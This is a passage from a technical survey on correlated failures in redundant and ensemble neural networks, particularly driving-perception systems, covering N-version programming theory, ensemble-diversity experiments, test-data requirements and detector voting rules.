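Suppose 99% of driving scenes are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5. A single network then fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599 of scenes, or 5,990 per million. If two such networks failed independently across all scenes, both would fail on 0.00599² of them, or about 36 per million. If they fail independently only within each type of scene, the joint failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or about 2,500 per million. This is about 70 times as many, and nearly all of these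 failures occur in the hard scenes.

No network influences another in this example. Within the hard scenes, each fails half the time, whether or not the others fail. Their failures are still correlated across all scenes because one network's failure is a strong sign that the scene is hard. Likewise, the 16.4 extra joint misses in the example with 1,000 pedestrians could occur entirely because some pedestrians are harder to detect than others.

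Eckhardt and Lee prove that independence requires *h* to be the same for practically every input, so a low failure rate is not evidence of independence. If developers eliminated every failure in the easy scenes, a single network would fail on 5,000 scenes per million instead of 5,990, but joint failures would stay at about 2,500. The ratio of joint failures to the number expected under independence would rise from 70 to 100. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

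Adding a third network does not necessarily solve the problem. If three networks vote on the scenes in the example, the majority fails on 0.50% of them, compared with 0.60% for a single network. If the networks failed independently, the majority would fail on only 0.011%. Voting can even increase the failure rate when most networks fail on the hard scenes. If each network fails with probability 0.0001 in easy scenes and 0.7 in hard ones, a single network fails on 0.71% of scenes and the majority on 0.78%.

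### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

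The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would give about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

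Some programs shared faults because students had made the same mistake in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the case of 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

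The experiment still suggests that redundancy helps. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and that the average pair failed together on about 13. This joint rate is about 36 times what it would be if the programs failed independently, but 54 times lower than the failure rate of a single program. The reduction fits Bloomfield and colleagues' summary of several software studies, in which a diverse pair typically reduced the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude.

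The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misstated what they had done. For neural networks, the result shows that separate development alone is weak evidence of independent errors. Developers cannot use it to estimate how strongly their own networks' errors are correlated.

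### Forced diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller removed this assumption in 1989. They considered forced diversity, in which a manager requires different development methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

Let *h*ᴬ(*x*) and *h*ᴮ(*x*) be the failure probabilities of versions built by methods A and B. The probability of a joint failure is

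mean of *h*ᴬ*h*ᴮ = (mean of *h*ᴬ) × (mean of *h*ᴮ) + covariance of *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and A and B then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A produces camera networks for which 1% of scenes are hard, all at dusk, and method B produces laser-scanner networks for which a different 1% are hard, all in heavy spray. As before, a network fails with probability 0.5 in its hard scenes and 0.001 in the others, so each network still fails on an average of 5,990 scenes per million. The expected number of joint failures depends on how much the two sets of hard scenes overlap.

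| Pair | Joint failures per million scenes |
|---|---|
| Two networks built by the same method | 2,501 |
| Different methods, a tenth of the hard scenes in common | 260 |
| Independent failures | 36 |
| Different methods, no hard scenes in common | 11 |

Networks forced to be diverse can therefore fail together less often than independent ones, but a small overlap in the scenes that are hard for them removes that advantage. If one scene in a thousand is hard for both networks, they fail together seven times as often as independent networks would, though still only about a tenth as often as two networks built by the same method.

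A mixed pair is always at least as good as the average of a pair built with A and a pair built with B, because (*h*ᴬ − *h*ᴮ)² cannot be negative and so *h*ᴬ*h*ᴮ is never larger than the average of the two squares. But a mixed pair can be worse than the better of those two pairs. Suppose the same 1% of scenes are hard for both methods, but networks built with B fail in only 10% of those scenes. A mixed pair then fails together on about 500 scenes per million, and two networks built with B on about 100, so choosing a weaker method for the sake of variety would make this system less safe.

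The covariance depends on which inputs are hard for each method, so developers have to estimate it from labelled tests rather than from the design. Retraining can change it. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified computer-network traffic as clean or as an attack. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of 170,603 test cases that it had previously classified correctly. A retrained camera network could likewise score better on its own tests but start to miss people whom the laser scanner also misses, so that the pair misses more people than before.

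## Experiments on whether diversity makes ensembles more robust

A count of joint misses describes two networks on the images that engineers used for the count. Developers also need to know how the networks will do on other images, taken in fog or through a dirty lens, and whether more diverse networks will hold up better there. Most experiments on this use image classification, in which a network assigns one class to a whole picture. They answer three separate questions:

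- Do several networks together do better than one?
- Does a more diverse ensemble do better than a less diverse one?
- Does a diversity score predict robustness among ensembles that have equally accurate members and use the same amount of computation?

An ensemble of five networks can beat a single network simply because it uses five times the computation. A more diverse ensemble can also beat a less diverse one because its members happen to be more accurate. A comparison isolates the effect of diversity only if computation and member accuracy are equal, and few experiments fully meet that condition.

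### Choosing five networks from twenty

Heidemann, Schwaiger and Roscher (2021), in *Measuring Ensemble Diversity and its Effects on Model Robustness*, tested whether diversity measures can be used to select the members of a robust ensemble. For each task, they trained 20 networks independently under the same conditions and compared all 15,504 possible ensembles of five on performance on corrupted images, detection of out-of-distribution images (images unlike the training data) and quality of uncertainty estimates.

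The ensembles differed significantly in robustness, especially in detecting out-of-distribution images, even though their members had the same training. The choice of five networks therefore matters. But choosing them by a diversity measure rarely worked better than choosing them by accuracy, whichever dataset or architecture the researchers used. Accuracy is a hard baseline to beat because developers measure it anyway.

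The experiment's 15,504 ensembles all draw on the same 20 networks. Each network belongs to 3,876 ensembles, so a single unusually robust network improves a quarter of the results. The networks also probably disagreed with one another to similar degrees, in which case the diversity scores varied too little to predict much. The result is therefore stronger evidence about identically trained networks than about deliberately different ones. Heidemann and colleagues see significant room for better ways of forming ensembles, but they may overestimate it, because the best of 15,504 ensembles on a given test set will lead partly by luck.

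### When a diversity score predicts the benefit of voting

Older experiments by Kuncheva and Whitaker show that whether diversity helps depends strongly on the range of diversity. They computed ten diversity measures for several collections of classifiers and correlated each measure with the improvement of a majority vote over the best member. The table gives the absolute values of the rank correlations.

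| Ensembles | How diversity varied | Correlation with the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated votes, three to nine members | Spread evenly over a wide range, with all pairs about equally dependent | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 possible vote patterns of three members, each right on 18 of 30 examples | Pairs could differ in dependence | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers trained on breast-cancer data | As it arose in training | 0.17 to 0.38 |

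In the simulations, every measure predicted the benefit almost perfectly, because the members had nearly equal accuracy and the researchers created large differences in diversity. With classifiers trained on real data, the same measures hardly predicted it. Even when members are equally accurate, a diversity score may not predict the benefit. One of the 563 patterns has an average Q of −0.16, which means the members tend to err on different examples, but the majority vote is right on only 17 of the 30 examples, one fewer than each member alone.

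In the breast-cancer experiment, double fault and difficulty rise with the benefit of voting, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.35. They should fall, because both are lower in more diverse ensembles. A likely reason is that both measures are high when the members are weak, and weak members leave the vote more room for improvement. Another experiment, with 500 ensembles of nine small neural networks that classified speech sounds, compared the measures with the accuracy of the vote itself, and double fault had a correlation of −0.95. The same measure can look excellent or misleading depending on whether researchers compare it with accuracy or with improvement.

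Kuncheva and Whitaker calculated both diversity and accuracy on labelled test data. A developer with those labels can measure the accuracy of the vote directly and does not need a diversity score to predict it. The score would be valuable if it predicted performance in conditions without labels, such as a kind of fog nobody has recorded, but these experiments did not include changed inputs.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit of large language models, applies a stricter control for the accuracy of ensemble members. It covers majority votes among 30 models, which form 27,405 possible ensembles of four. It computes partial correlations between diversity scores and the gain from voting, after removing what the members' accuracies already predict about both. The coefficients for disagreement range from −0.83 to +0.26 across the analyses, so even their sign is unstable.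 Those for double fault stay negative, between −0.86 and −0.38, as expected if joint errors limit the gain.

The evidence for double fault is less secure than it might seem from a sample of 27,405 ensembles. When the auditors resampled whole models, one of two 95% intervals on a multiple-choice benchmark ran from −0.52 to +0.05, which includes no association. Voting on multiple-choice questions is also very different from interpreting camera images. The audit does show that a correlation between diversity and success can reflect how good the individual members are.

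Some researchers report better results with refined diversity scores. *Boosting Ensemble Accuracy by Revisiting Ensemble Diversity Metrics* (Wu, 2021) used ten networks for each of two image datasets, which allow 1,013 ensembles of two or more networks for each dataset, and found that new diversity scores could identify good ones. This finding concerns accuracy, not robustness to changed images. *An Analysis of Diversity Measures* notes that experimental comparisons of such measures have usually given confusing results.

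### Several small networks or one large one

An ensemble's advantage over its individual members is well established. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa, 2025) compared single networks with ensembles of ten on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10: one network | CIFAR-10: ten networks | CIFAR-100: one network | CIFAR-100: ten networks |
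|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| VGG16 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 65.3 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |

These gains were on unaltered images, and the ensembles took ten times as much training. Sakai and colleagues tried to avoid most of that extra training by fully training one network, adding random noise to copies of its parameters and briefly retraining each copy. For VGG16, this ensemble was slightly better than ten independent networks. For EfficientNetB0 on CIFAR-100, it reached only 72.8%, barely above a single network. Independent starting points therefore seem to matter for some architectures, though the retrained copies also had less training.

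Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, found that averaging slightly lowers the training loss of image-generating networks but improves the quality of the pictures little or not at all.

A developer who has the computing power for several networks could instead use it for one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, for which lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network both scored about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that was collected in the same way but on which networks usually do worse.

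The ensemble and the larger single network also improved on much the same images. Abe and colleagues calculated how much each gained over a single ResNet-18 on each image. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, which they say is about what one would expect from two ensembles, or two single networks, of matching performance. If the ensemble had corrected a kind of error that a larger network cannot, the correlation should have been lower.

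### Robustness at equal accuracy

A network that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on changed ones too. To separate this general gain in accuracy from any added robustness, Abe and colleagues used effective robustness, a concept from earlier work on single networks. When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on a shifted dataset against their accuracy on the ordinary test set, the points often lie close to a line. A method is effectively robust only if its results lie above that line.

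Suppose single networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary images reach 75% on shifted ones, and those with 92% reach 78%. An ensemble that reaches 92% and 78% is better than the 90% networks, but no better than a single network with 92%. If the ensemble reached 81% on the shifted images, the extra three points would be effective robustness.

Abe and colleagues fitted the lines to 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet architectures and formed ensembles of four. They tested the ensembles on distribution shifts, such as images of the same classes from another source, and on artificial corruptions such as blur and fog. The ensembles fell on the same lines as the single networks. The fitted coefficients for accuracy differed by at most 1%, and measures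 that use the predicted probabilities gave the same result.

Ensembles that mixed architectures weren't effectively robust either. To build them, the researchers grouped the existing networks by accuracy and drew four at random from each group, so that the members were about equally accurate but differed in design and training method.

Of the experiments on image classifiers, those by Abe and colleagues come closest to varying only diversity, although they match accuracy but not computation. Their results contradict the belief that an ensemble has special protection against unfamiliar conditions that is not reflected in its ordinary test score. An ensemble may still be the practical choice. Abe and colleagues consider it a reliable way to improve a network on both ordinary and shifted images, and training a single network to match it is not always straightforward. They also warn that the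 findings may apply only to large neural networks, and not to ensembles of simpler models such as decision trees.

### Disagreement as a warning signal

Even if diversity does not correct errors on unfamiliar images, it could help to flag them. The members might disagree more on such images because they have no shared training examples to guide them. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty, as mutual information does, into the members' average uncertainty and the spread between members.

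They measure uncertainty as 1 − Σ *p*² instead of entropy, where the sum runs over the classes and *p* is the probability given to each. It is zero when a network puts all its confidence in one class. Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The ensemble gives 0.7 and 0.3, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The difference of 0.08 between the ensemble's uncertainty and the average is the spread between the members.

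The spread among the members' predictions was larger on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were individually equally uncertain, the difference shrank to a few percentage points at most or was not statistically significant. The members disagree more on shifted images mainly because each is less certain there, so their disagreement adds little warning beyond a single network's own uncertainty.

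This weakens the argument that training images should be selected by mutual information because disagreement separates images the network lacks experience of from images that are unclear. Abe and colleagues advise caution about interpreting disagreement this way. Ranking images by mutual information can still be useful in practice, as Haussmann and colleagues' detection experiments suggest, but perhaps not for the reason usually given.

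### Training networks to disagree

The ensembles described so far get their diversity from chance or from different designs, but developers can also search or train for it. Cardoso, Hart and colleagues (2021) searched for networks that make different errors, without selecting them for accuracy, and trained each one in the ordinary way. On three image datasets, the resulting ensembles were significantly more accurate than ensembles built without this search. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) adds to the loss a diversity term calculated on out-of-distribution images, and reports better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images. The benefit was large when the members shared some parameters, presumably because they would otherwise be nearly identical.

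The largest of these tests uses ImageNet. In Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, the method, called SED, builds on an earlier one known as A2D, which rewards pairs of networks for disagreeing on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two members give to the class that one of them prefers, the A2D loss is

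−ln[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

When both members give the class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 1.71. When one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the loss is 0.20, so training pushes their predictions apart.

SED applies the loss to the ordinary training images, so it needs no outside images. It weights each image by its difficulty so that the members can disagree mainly where the ensemble is already wrong. The weight is the ensemble's loss on the image divided by the square of the average loss in the current batch. An image with four times the average loss gets a weight of 1 when the average is 4, and a weight of 8 once the average has fallen to 0.5. The loss therefore encourages disagreement only weakly early in training, when nearly every image is hard. SED also compares just one random pair of members per batch, whereas comparing every pair in a 50-member ensemble would take 1,225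 comparisons.

The members share most of a large image network pretrained on a bigger collection, ImageNet-21k, and differ only in their last two layers. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly by averaging the outputs of five members. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Strongest corruptions |
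|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 38.5 |
| Five with different training settings | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| Five trained with DivDis, another disagreement method | 85.1 | 36.3 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Five trained with A2D | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 40.3 |
| Five trained with SED | 85.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 40.6 |

(SED's first and last figures come from a separate comparison in the paper, which puts its other two at 42.4 and 48.1.)

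SED raised accuracy by about five points on ImageNet-A and four on ImageNet-R, with practically no change on ordinary images. With 50 members, it reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.5% and 48.5% for 50 networks with different settings. Because accuracy on ordinary images did not rise, this looks like the effective robustness that Abe and colleagues failed to find. It is the best evidence here that deliberate diversity can help under distribution shift.

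But disagreement may not account for all of the gain. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that training random pairs of members sometimes produced diversity and better results even without the disagreement term. They also averaged the parameters of the five SED members into one network, which reached 46.1% on ImageNet-R and kept about a third of the ensemble's gain over the original network. Disagreement can also do harm. The DivDis ensemble did worse on ImageNet-R than a single network, even though its training used unlabelled ImageNet-R images.

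Disagreement among SED's members also helped identify unusual images. In one version, the five members gave an average of 1.36 different answers per image on ordinary ImageNet and 4.68 on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals from outside the ImageNet classes. Given a random image from each set, the disagreement score ranked the iNaturalist image as more unusual 97.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the best ordinary ensemble, scored by its average confidence. This small improvement came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary images, to 82.9%.

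The version best at detecting corrupted images lost far more accuracy, because all five members gave different answers on nearly every image and the ensemble classified only 1% of ordinary images correctly. It might serve as a separate monitor but could not also do the classifying. Rubinstein and colleagues also picked each version by its detection performance on the same shifted datasets that they report, so the results are somewhat optimistic for unanticipated shifts.

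### Adversarial perturbations

Diversity is an intuitive defence against adversarial attacks, because a small change to an input that fools one network may not fool another. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) adds two terms to the training loss to encourage diversity. The first rewards the ensemble for spreading its probability over more classes. The second rewards the members for ranking the wrong classes differently, so that they can be diverse and still agree on the right class.

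On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, networks trained this way were much more diverse than ordinary ones, even when the researchers switched off the second term, which rewards diversity directly. The first term gives the members more freedom in how they distribute their probabilities, and they are unlikely to all use it in the same way. If such an ensemble resists an attack better, the cause could be the diversity or the softer probabilities that come with it.

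The larger difficulty is the choice of attack. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can search for a single change that lowers the members' average score, instead of fooling one member and hoping that the change works on the others. A defence may also survive a standard attack only because it makes harmful changes within the size limit harder to find. Researchers therefore have to test it with attacks designed for that defence, using more search steps and several starting points. Many defences that looked strong in standard tests have failed these tests, and high diversity on clean test images is no substitute for them. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) supports the use of diverse ensembles as a defence but acknowledges that nobody had yet defined how increased diversity translates into increased robustness.

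### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways that their conclusions need not contradict each other.

| Study | What it compares | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Ten networks and one of the same size | Ordinary |
| Abe and colleagues | Ensembles and single networks of equal accuracy | Distribution shift and corruptions |
| Heidemann and colleagues | Selection by diversity and selection by accuracy | Corruptions and out-of-distribution images |
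| Wu | Diversity scores for selecting an ensemble | Ordinary |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Ensembles built with and without a search for diversity | Ordinary |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Members trained to disagree and members trained separately | Distribution shift, corruptions and out-of-distribution images |

The benefit of diversity may depend partly on how the images change. SED beat the ensemble with different training settings by 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.2 on ImageNet-R, but on the strongest corruptions it beat A2D by only 0.3. A drawing of a dog lacks the fur texture that one member may rely on, but a member that relies on the outline can still recognise it. Heavy noise damages both texture and outline, so relying on different features helps less. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, diversity would help more with an unusual object, such as a person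 in a costume, than with an ordinary pedestrian in dense fog.

Ensembles of small networks tend to benefit from a loss that rewards diversity, but large networks such as ResNet-18 tend to form worse ensembles under it, because each member loses more accuracy than the ensemble gains. Discouraging diversity does little harm to large networks and sometimes helps them. This is partly because large networks already classify many images correctly and with confidence, and their predictions on those images can differ substantially only if at least one member gets worse. For example, if two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.98, the ensemble's cross-entropy loss is 0.02. If one member drops to 0.58, the average is 0.78 and the loss rises to 0.25. SED's weights reduce this problem by concentrating the disagreement on images with a high loss, which may be why SED succeeds where other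 methods fail.

Researchers also measure diversity in different ways, and the outcome they study may be the ensemble's accuracy, its gain over the best member or its ability to flag unfamiliar images. A positive result for one combination of measure and outcome is not evidence for another combination.

Finally, weak baselines make diversity look better than it is. The ordinary ensemble in Rubinstein and colleagues' comparison also varied only the last two layers, and its five members averaged 1.05 different answers per image on ordinary ImageNet. Because that ensemble had almost no diversity, the comparison does not show whether SED would beat five networks trained separately from scratch. The best of the five networks with different training settings classified 40.7% of the most strongly corrupted images correctly, as many as the SED ensemble. The researchers identified that network using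 the test labels, which a developer would not have, but its result suggests that better training settings could have improved robustness to corruptions as much as diversity did.

For a car, the relevant baseline is whatever else could run on the same computer in the same time. Five complete networks should therefore be compared with a single network that uses five times the computation of one member. Five SED members that share most of their layers need little more computation than one network. But if the shared layers lose the faint outline of a man in a wheelchair at dusk, none of the five members can recover it.

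## Whether redundant driving-perception networks fail together

Developers who put two complete networks in a car often want both to detect more pedestrians and to show that the system is safe with an affordable amount of test data. If the networks fail independently, developers need far less test data to show this. But if the networks tend to fail on the same scenes, most of that reduction disappears, and a safety case that assumes independence overstates how safe the car is.

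### The test-data argument for redundancy

If a network never fails on *N* independent test images, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *N*, the same as for a scene type that never appears in *N* encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, a developer therefore needs about 300 million labelled images without a failure.

Two independent networks that each fail on 1 image in 10,000 would fail together on 1 in 100 million. Testing each of them takes only 30,000 images. (A careful developer would use about 37,000, because two separate tests give two chances of a misleading result.)

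Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how many labelled frames such a test would need in Germany, where 4 people died per billion kilometres driven in 2019. Their most favourable case assumes that automated cars must be ten times safer, that perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, and that one frame every 10 metres is enough. A direct test would then need 1.5 trillion labelled frames without a fatal failure. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. With two independent networks, the number would fall to 52 million frames, and with three to 1.5 million. Several of the inputs are rough assumptions, but even if the estimate for the direct test is a hundred times too high, it would still need 15 billion labelled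 frames.

The argument for two networks has four premises:

1. The system fails only when both networks fail on the same input.
2. Each network fails on at most 1 input in 10,000.
3. A failure of one network does not make a failure of the other more likely.
4. The test inputs are independent of each other and typical of the road.

If all four premises hold, the system fails on at most 1 input in 100 million. Tests can establish premise 2 if premise 4 is true, and a direct test of the whole system also depends on premise 4. Premise 1 is a design decision. It holds for missed pedestrians if the car reacts whenever either network reports a pedestrian, but the car then also reacts to both networks' false alarms.

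Premise 3 is the doubtful one. The Eckhardt–Lee model already gives a reason to expect it to fail, since some scenes are hard for every network. Gottschalk and colleagues show how little correlation it takes to spoil the argument. If both networks fail at a low rate *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the joint failure rate is approximately

*ρp* + *p*².

The table applies this to a target of 1 joint failure in 100 million.

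| Correlation of failures | Each network may fail on | Failure-free test images per network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 16,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 0.25 | 1 in 25 million | 75 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 60 million | 180 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A correlation of 0.01 between the networks' failures, which would be negligible in most fields, here multiplies the test data required by 100. The saving from redundancy remains only if the correlation is about as small as the failure rate.

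According to Gottschalk and colleagues, proving that the correlation is that small takes about as much data as the direct test. Relying on independence would therefore save a developer little or no data. For example, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the joint failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100 million. A test with a few million images would almost certainly contain no joint failure at either rate, so it could not distinguish between them.

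### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between real networks, on tasks far simpler than driving. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or CIFAR-10 photographs. The two networks in a pair trained either on the same images or on separate halves of the data. They also varied the architecture and the method for setting the starting parameters. Each result below is an average over ten runs. The share of images that both networks get wrong can be calculated from the correlation and the accuracy.

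| Task | What differs between the networks | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Only chance in training | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Architecture, starting method and data | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Only chance in training | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Photographs | Architecture and starting method | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
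| Photographs | Architecture, starting method and data | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Using a different architecture made practically no difference, though the second architecture was just the first with one extra layer. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation but also made them less accurate. On letters the two effects cancelled out, and on photographs the pair failed together more often than when trained on the same data. A team that reported only the correlation would have recorded an improvement. The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the data to keep the comparison fair.

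If differences in difficulty explain the correlation, it should vanish among equally difficult images. To test this, the researchers sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For pairs that differed in all three respects, the correlation was about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident one. The groups are coarse, so images within each still differ somewhat in difficulty. Even so, the result for the most confident group is worrying for a car. When one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too, and their confident agreement gives later software no sign of an error. Some of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

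The researchers then trained two networks to fail on different letters by adding a loss term that penalises a network for assigning probability to the other network's wrong answer. With a moderate weight on this term, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and the share of letters that at least one network got right rose by almost a percentage point from 93.5%. With a very large weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

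Results with five networks were similar. When trained separately, each recognised about 91% of the letters, and at least one was right on 96%. If their failures had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 6 letters in a million instead of 4 in 100. The extra loss term raised the share of letters that at least one network got right to 97%, but lowered the share that a majority got right from 92% to 90%. Another loss term, which penalised the correlation directly, produced negative correlations but improved the results less.

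Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In the last experiment, five networks each received a view of a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.24 without any special training.

| Five networks | Average error of one | All five wrong | All five wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
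| Same view of a letter | 9% | 4% | 0.0006% |
| Different views of a digit | 25% | 3% | 0.09% |

Networks given different views failed together about one-eighth as often as a single network failed, while networks given the same view failed together about half as often. Joint failures across different views were still about 30 times more frequent than they would be if the networks failed independently. Majority voting across the five views was correct on 82% of the digits, no better than the best single view, but adding up the networks' probabilities gave 89%. Training the networks for independence brought no further benefit.

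Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that correlations like these would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten, which is generous. The lowest average correlation for the views, 0.15, corresponds to a factor of about seven and comes from a training run that left four of the five networks less than 40% accurate. The 0.24 from ordinary training corresponds to a factor of four, which would still require more than 300 billion test frames in their most favourable case.

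These experiments are too limited to show whether perception networks in cars fail together, and Gottschalk and colleagues call them preliminary. The networks had only two or three convolutional layers and failed on 9% to 34% of the images, whereas the test-data argument requires networks that fail on 1 in 10,000. The correlation could differ at such low rates, and could well be higher, because the failures that remain in a very good network tend to be on hard inputs. The experiments do show that separate data, separate designs and special training do not guarantee independence even on easy tasks, so a developer who claims independence for a car's networks has to provide evidence.

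### Traffic signs and majority votes

N-version perception applies the idea of N-version programming to trained networks. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, tested it on handwritten digits and 62 types of Belgian traffic signs. He measured coverage of errors, the share of test images that at least one model classifies correctly, and certainty, the share that every model classifies correctly. Adding a model can never lower coverage of errors or raise certainty.

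On the digits, the best of three models was right on 98.91% of 10,000 test images, and at least one of the three was right on 99.34%. The best model therefore made 109 errors, and both other models also failed on 66 (61%) of those images, even though the three used different algorithms (a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine). Machida reports similar results for traffic signs. Giving models slightly altered copies of the image, for example with noise or shifted pixels, also raised coverage and required no additional model.

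Coverage shows only that at least one model has the right answer. The car must also select that answer, and Machida found that a majority vote of three models does not always beat the best of them. The vote does better than the best model when only that model is wrong, and worse when only that model is right. If the other two are weaker and share many errors, the second case is more common and the vote is less accurate overall.

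Developers can give some models or some errors more weight, as *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) does. Weighting can make the vote less likely to result in a dangerous mistake, but it cannot produce the correct reading when every model misreads the sign.

### How the fusion rule trades misses against false alarms

Voting is more complicated in object detection because an image can contain many objects, and detectors may report different numbers of them. The software first groups detections that have the same class and overlapping boxes, then decides which groups to keep. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for this decision. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps those that at least half of the detectors report, and the unanimous rule keeps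 those that all of them report.

Suppose three detectors process images of 1,000 pedestrians. All three find 860, exactly two find 70, exactly one finds 40, and none finds the remaining 30. They also report people in 125 places where there is nobody. All three agree on 5 of these false detections, two agree on 15, and only one detector reports each of the other 105.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False detections | Correct, out of 1,125 |
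|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone (average) | 80 | 50 | 88.4% |
| Affirmative | 30 | 125 | 86.2% |
| Consensus | 70 | 20 | 92.0% |
| Unanimous | 140 | 5 | 87.1% |

The affirmative rule misses the fewest pedestrians but produces two and a half times as many false detections as a single detector. The consensus rule removes most of the false detections but hardly reduces the misses. It has the best overall score because the score treats a missed pedestrian and a false detection as equally bad, which a safety engineer would not do. If only one of the three detectors registers a man in a wheelchair at dusk, the consensus rule discards that detection.

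No rule can find the 30 pedestrians that all three detectors miss. Only the affirmative rule matches premise 1 of the test-data argument, so a developer who relies on that argument has to accept the false detections or filter them another way. A tracker can remove those that last a single frame, but it may also delay the reaction to a real person. With two detectors, the consensus rule is the same as the affirmative rule, because half of two is one.

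Nagao and Machida extend coverage and certainty from whole images to single objects, which gives limits on the accuracy of any voting rule. In the example, all detectors are wrong on 35 of the 1,125 items, so the upper limit is 96.9%. At least one is wrong on 265, so the lower limit is 76.4%. Engineers can calculate both limits before they choose a rule, but a rule would reach the upper limit only if it picked a correct detector whenever at least one is right.

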